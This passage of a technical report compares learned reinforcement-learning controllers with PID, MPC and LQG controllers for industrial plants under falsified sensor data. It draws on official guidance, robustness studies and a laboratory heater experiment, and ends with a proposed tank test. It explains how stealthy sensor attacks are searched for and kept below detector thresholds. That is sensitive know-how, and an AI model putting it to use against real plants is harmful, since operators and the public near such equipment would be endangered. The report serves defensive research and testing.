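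An attacker with this access could replace the commands of either a PID loop or a learned policy, so the choice between them would hardly limit the harm. The targeted models include safety controllers, so a shutdown system is independent only if an intruder in the ordinary control system cannot reach it.

NSA and the other agencies also write in the advisory that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working tools for these attacks. They don't name any learned controller as a target.

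Neither the advisory nor the deployment accounts describe an incident in which someone falsified the inputs of a learned industrial controller. So few of these controllers are in use that the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how well they would withstand an attack. Owners may also keep incidents private or mistake false data for a faulty sensor.

### What official guidance asks of operators

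CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance asks owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they do use AI, it asks them to:

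- limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop;
- make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance when it should;
- define safe operating limits and record the AI's inputs and outputs;
- test the system away from production, eventually with real hardware;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails or comes under attack.

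It also advises that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions.

The ENEOS project followed much of this advice before the agencies published it. Its controller now moves the valves without approval for each change, but the agencies ask owners only to limit such control. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the tank's level measurement froze, the tank would overflow in three to five minutes, so a human in the loop might not be enough there.

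The guidance's most useful recommendation against false measurements is to check the AI against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, and against what staff can see and hear for themselves. It doesn't compare learned controllers with PID or MPC, and the same check would help all three.

Some of the advice is hard to follow with a controller in the cloud. The agencies prefer systems in which the plant sends data out and nobody outside has a permanent connection back in. That suits an AI that only predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but a cloud controller has to send commands back to the plant, which gives attackers another possible way in. Running the controller on a computer inside the plant avoids that connection.

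Logs of a policy's inputs and outputs need protection. They help engineers work out what went wrong after an attack, but they also contain the data an attacker needs to train an imitation of the policy, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did with their battery controllers.

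## What can simulations and testbeds settle?

Researchers have to compare controllers in simulations and on laboratory equipment, because nobody would falsify a working refinery's measurements for that purpose. A single simulated run can prove that a controller fails in the model, but successful runs cannot prove that it never fails, however many there are. A badly matched comparison can also favour either the learned or the conventional controller.

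### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether the type of controller matters, researchers have to keep everything else the same:

- The controllers perform equally well when the measurements are true.
- They read the same sensors and have the same limits on how far and how fast they can move the valve.
- They have the same range checks, detectors and shutdown systems.
- The attacker searches separately for the worst attack on each controller, with the same budget and effort.
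- The researchers train each learned controller several times.
- They report more than one measure of harm.

Tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show why performance without an attack also matters. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary policy that earned a reward of 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the strongest one. A policy trained to respond smoothly to small input changes earned 3,632 and 3,028, so it lost far less to the attack but was only half as good in normal operation. A third policy, which had a memory and had also trained against a learned attacker, earned 6,157 and 4,806, so robustness did not require giving up that much normal performance.

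Matching the sensors is awkward because engineers often choose a learned policy so that it can read many of them. One solution is to add a linear controller that reads the same sensors as the policy. The likely cause of any vulnerability is then the number of inputs if both controllers have it, or the network if only the policy does.

Several training runs are necessary because the same method can produce very different policies. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the final policies are often unstable on a simulated industrial benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. If one training run in ten produces a fragile policy, five runs have a 59% chance of producing none, and 21 runs have an 11% chance. Researchers should also report the worst policy, because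 the median would hide a rare fragile one.

According to *RoAd-RL*, studies of learned policies are hard to compare even with each other, because they use different attacks, measures and limits on the attacker. Its benchmark therefore repeats each test with several attack sizes and random seeds, and can report the average of the worst runs alongside the overall average. In tests on a simulated moon lander and a simulated motorway, some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, so researchers should also test every defence without an attack.

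### How a fixed attack can reverse the ranking

Suppose a conventional controller and a learned one are each used to control the level in a tank with two level sensors. Each controller combines the two readings into one number and compares it with the set point. The conventional controller adds 80% of the first reading to 20% of the second, while the learned controller, after training, adds −20% of the first to 120% of the second. When both measurements are true, both combinations equal the real level, so the two controllers behave identically.

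The attacker can make either sensor read 10 centimetres too low, but not both. The water then settles at these distances from the set point:

| Attack | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor reads 10 cm too low | 8 cm too high | 2 cm too low |
| Second sensor reads 10 cm too low | 2 cm too high | 12 cm too high |

The learned controller's worst case is 12 centimetres, compared with 8 for the conventional controller, so the learned controller is more vulnerable. But an attacker who studied only the conventional controller would falsify the first sensor, and the learned controller would look four times as robust if researchers reused that attack on it.

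Searching for attacks on each controller separately doesn't fully solve the problem if one search works badly, as happened with the learned policies in the microgrid study by Shereen and colleagues. Researchers should also try every attack on every controller and keep each controller's worst result.

### What a failed search leaves open

If an attack makes the simulated tank overflow, anyone can rerun the simulation and check. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that this works for requirements that something bad never happens. But to test whether the level eventually returns to normal, researchers have to set a deadline, because a tank that hasn't recovered after an hour might still recover later.

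Showing that no attack causes an overflow is much harder. If a false reading can take 11 values and changes once a minute, there are about 3 · 10⁶² possible sequences in an hour. A search cannot try them all, although a mathematical proof could cover them. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise treats a failure search as a way to find counterexamples, not as a proof of correctness.

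Random tests can at least limit how common failures are. After N tests without a failure, Corso and colleagues bound the chance that the true failure rate is p or higher by

2 · exp(−2Np²).

For a failure rate of 1%, the bound requires about 18,400 tests to bring this probability below 5%. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation requires only 299 tests, because the chance of passing all of them is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. Both figures assume randomly chosen inputs. If one input sequence in a million floods the tank, a few hundred random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker will search for it.

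A guided search can miss it too. Zhang and colleagues attacked the ordinary HalfCheetah policy in six ways, with the same limit on the change to each input:

| Attack | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7,117 |
| Earlier gradient-guided attack | 5,761 |
| Random noise | 5,486 |
| Largest immediate change in the commands | 1,836 |
| Earlier attack without access to the policy's gradients | 1,637 |
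| Strongest earlier attack | 489 |
| Attack trained by reinforcement learning | −660 |

The policy kept 81% of its reward under the earlier gradient-guided attack, but the strongest attack made it run backwards. Testing only the earlier attack would therefore have understated the policy's vulnerability. The strongest attack didn't use gradients and learned by trial and error which false readings lowered the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the worst falsification for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Training solves it only approximately, so even a reward of −660 may not be the worst case.

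*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier methods for making policies robust also did not withstand stronger attacks. The choice of search method can reverse which controller appears more vulnerable. For the engine tested by Song and colleagues, one method broke a learned controller in all 30 runs and the PI controller in none, while another broke the PI controller in 11 and the learned one in none.

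Failing to find a damaging attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a network than for a PI loop on a linear plant, where engineers can calculate the worst case. Both the steep and the flat stretches in a network's response, described earlier, can mislead a search.

Comparing a calculated bound for a PI loop with a search result for a learned policy would also favour the policy. The regions that Huisman and colleagues calculated for their PI controllers contain every state the attacker can cause, so they may overstate the harm. A search can only understate the harm, because it may miss the worst attack.

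Researchers could test a search for weaknesses by planting one, for example by modifying a trained policy to respond sharply to one unusual combination of readings. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

When a search does find a failure, the neural network isn't always the cause. Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy that was a plain lookup table, on a small grid with traps. It always reached its goal when it knew its true position, but an attacker who could replace that position with a neighbouring square repeatedly drove it into a trap. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided almost all of the harm.

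### What simulated plants leave out

The worst attack in a simulation may not be the worst on the real plant. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) describes a learned controller used both in simulation and on real equipment to control two tanks, one above the other. The real tanks could overflow, with some of the upper tank's water falling into the lower one, and their sensors gave noisy voltages instead of true water levels.

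Omissions like these can favour one kind of controller:

| Missing from the simulation | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Errors in the plant model | Favours learned controllers and MPC if their model is the one used for testing |
| Sensor noise | Makes every controller look safer, because detectors can have tighter limits |
| Delays | Favours controllers that respond steeply |
| Valve friction and wear | Exaggerates the effect of tiny command changes, but hides the damage from constant movement |

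The effect of model errors is the hardest to predict. A learned policy trained on a perfect copy of the test plant has an advantage it would lose in a factory. But an attack that coordinates small changes to many sensors may also depend on that perfect copy, so both the policy and the attack could work less well on a real plant.

The effect of a delay is easier to calculate. In the two-square-metre tank, each percentage point of valve opening changes the level by 0.1 millimetres a second. A proportional controller with a slope of K points per metre keeps the level stable only if

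0.0001 · K · delay < π/2,

with the delay in seconds. A slope of 100 tolerates a delay of up to 157 seconds. A slope of 1,600, like the steep part of the earlier tank policy, tolerates less than ten. A simulation without delays would hide this difference.

Valve friction can cause problems for either controller. If a sticky valve ignores command changes smaller than one point, a false reading that moves the command by half a point doesn't move the valve. In a PI loop, however, the integral term may keep growing until the valve suddenly jumps, and the level can then swing indefinitely. A simulation with a frictionless valve would make the PI loop look better than it is.

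### Sensor attacks on a laboratory heater

For linear controllers, researchers have compared calculated harm with the harm on real equipment. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) used a small teaching kit with two heaters, each with a temperature sensor. The heaters are close enough to warm each other. The controller set their power from 0 to 100% once a second to hold both at 40 °C in a room at about 21 °C.

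One controller, LQG, combined a Kalman filter with a linear-quadratic regulator. The other, LQI, added integral action and held the temperatures closer to 40 °C in normal operation. Alarms came from either a chi-squared detector or one that used a running average of residuals, which makes small persistent errors easier to notice. Umsonst and Sandberg set both detectors to give a false alarm about every 20 seconds, far too often for a real plant. Detectors set to give fewer false alarms would have allowed more harm.

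The simulated intruder knew the models of the plant, controller and detector, and could read and change both temperature measurements. The aim was to heat the plant as much as possible without an alarm:

| Controller and detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Alarm during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, averaging detector | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C | No |
| LQI, averaging detector | 9.1 °C | 14.1 °C | Yes |
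| LQG, chi-squared detector | 16.8 °C | 18.1 °C | No |
| LQG with added noise, chi-squared detector | 18.3 °C | 17.8 °C | Yes, almost at once |

In the three LQG tests, the measured rise was within about 25% of the prediction. In the LQI test, it was 54% higher than predicted, partly because a preparatory stage of the attack had already warmed the heater by about 2.5 degrees. The predictions came from a linear model, while the real heaters are nonlinear, and some predictions were too high and others too low.

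With the same LQG controller, the temperature rose five times as far under the chi-squared detector as under the averaging one, although both were set for the same rate of false alarms. In both tests, the detector's output settled at a constant value near its threshold. This did not trigger the automatic alarm, but an operator looking at a chart would probably have found it suspicious.

Under LQI, which adds integral action, the attack raised the temperature almost four times as far as under LQG with the same detector, but it was also harder to hide. To avoid an alarm, the intruder had to know the controller's internal state. Five minutes of watching the measurements was enough to estimate it under LQG, but under LQI the estimate was still wrong enough after half an hour to set off alarms. An intruder who learned the state in some other way could do more harm under LQI without setting off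 an alarm.

Adding a little random noise inside the LQG controller also hid its state. This exposed the attack with little effect on normal operation, but it didn't reduce the heating.

Umsonst and Sandberg did not test a neural policy. A policy without memory would have no internal state to hide from an attacker, so it might lack the protection that integral action gave in their study. The detector's estimator could still provide some protection.

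### Learned controllers on process testbeds

There appears to be no published experiment in which a learned controller ran a water-treatment or process testbed while someone falsified its measurements. Researchers have done the parts separately.

Some researchers have attacked real equipment under conventional control. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* describes staged attacks on four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network. Recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant with six stages, cover seven days of normal operation and four days under attack. *SRLR* (2025) and other works use SWaT to study attack detection. Such recordings are useful for testing a detector but not a new controller, because the recorded water levels don't respond to its commands.

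Researchers have run learned controllers on real equipment, such as the two stacked tanks, but with true measurements. They have tested learned control under false data mostly in simulation. Vu and Doan (2026) designed a learned controller to withstand false data and disturbances within fixed actuator limits, but the example in their paper, *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, is a two-link robot rather than a process plant.

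Reinforcement learning is rare on real process equipment. Lawrence and colleagues suggest this is because it requires extra engineering and software, can take a great deal of data to train, and raises pressing concerns about stability. These obstacles are smaller on a laboratory tank, where a policy can train in simulation first and a mistake only spills water.

### A test on one tank

A laboratory tank would be enough for a first direct comparison. It would need two level sensors, a flow meter on its outlet, a separate gauge to record the true level, and an independent switch to close the inlet before an overflow. The attacker must not be able to alter the gauge or the switch.

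1. Build four kinds of controller that use all three sensors: a PI loop that also adjusts for the measured outflow, an MPC, a neural policy, and a linear controller trained in the same way as the policy. Train the last two 20 times each.
2. Tune the controllers until they handle the same changes in demand and set point about equally well with true measurements. Their average squared errors should differ by no more than 10%, and none should leave a standing error of more than a centimetre.
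3. Give them all the same valve limits, range checks and detector.
4. Fix the attack budgets in advance. They should include a constant bias, a frozen reading, a slow drift and small coordinated changes to all three sensors.
5. Search for the worst attack on each controller in simulation, using several methods and the same number of runs. Include a policy with a planted weakness to check the search, then try every attack on every controller.
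6. Repeat the worst attacks on the real tank, several times each.
7. Report the largest true deviation, the time taken to reach the safety limit, the total valve movement and the recovery time. For the trained controllers, give both the median and the worst result.

Adding a constant bias to both level sensors can show whether the comparison is fair. The bias should eventually shift the water levels by the same amount under every controller that tracks its setpoints accurately, so a much smaller shift would suggest poor tracking.

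The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference counts as meaningful, for example a deviation at least 50% larger. The case against learned controllers would be stronger if most of the neural policies did worse than both the PI loop and the MPC by more than that margin under small coordinated changes to the measurements, both in simulation and on the real tank. If the trained linear controllers did just as badly, the cause would more likely be the training or the way the controllers combine sensor readings than the neural network.

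The case for learned controllers would be stronger if even the worst neural policy stayed within the margin at every attack budget, provided the search had found the planted weakness. If the policies differed more from each other than from the PI loop, an engineer would learn little from knowing that a controller was neural and would have to test the policy intended for the plant.
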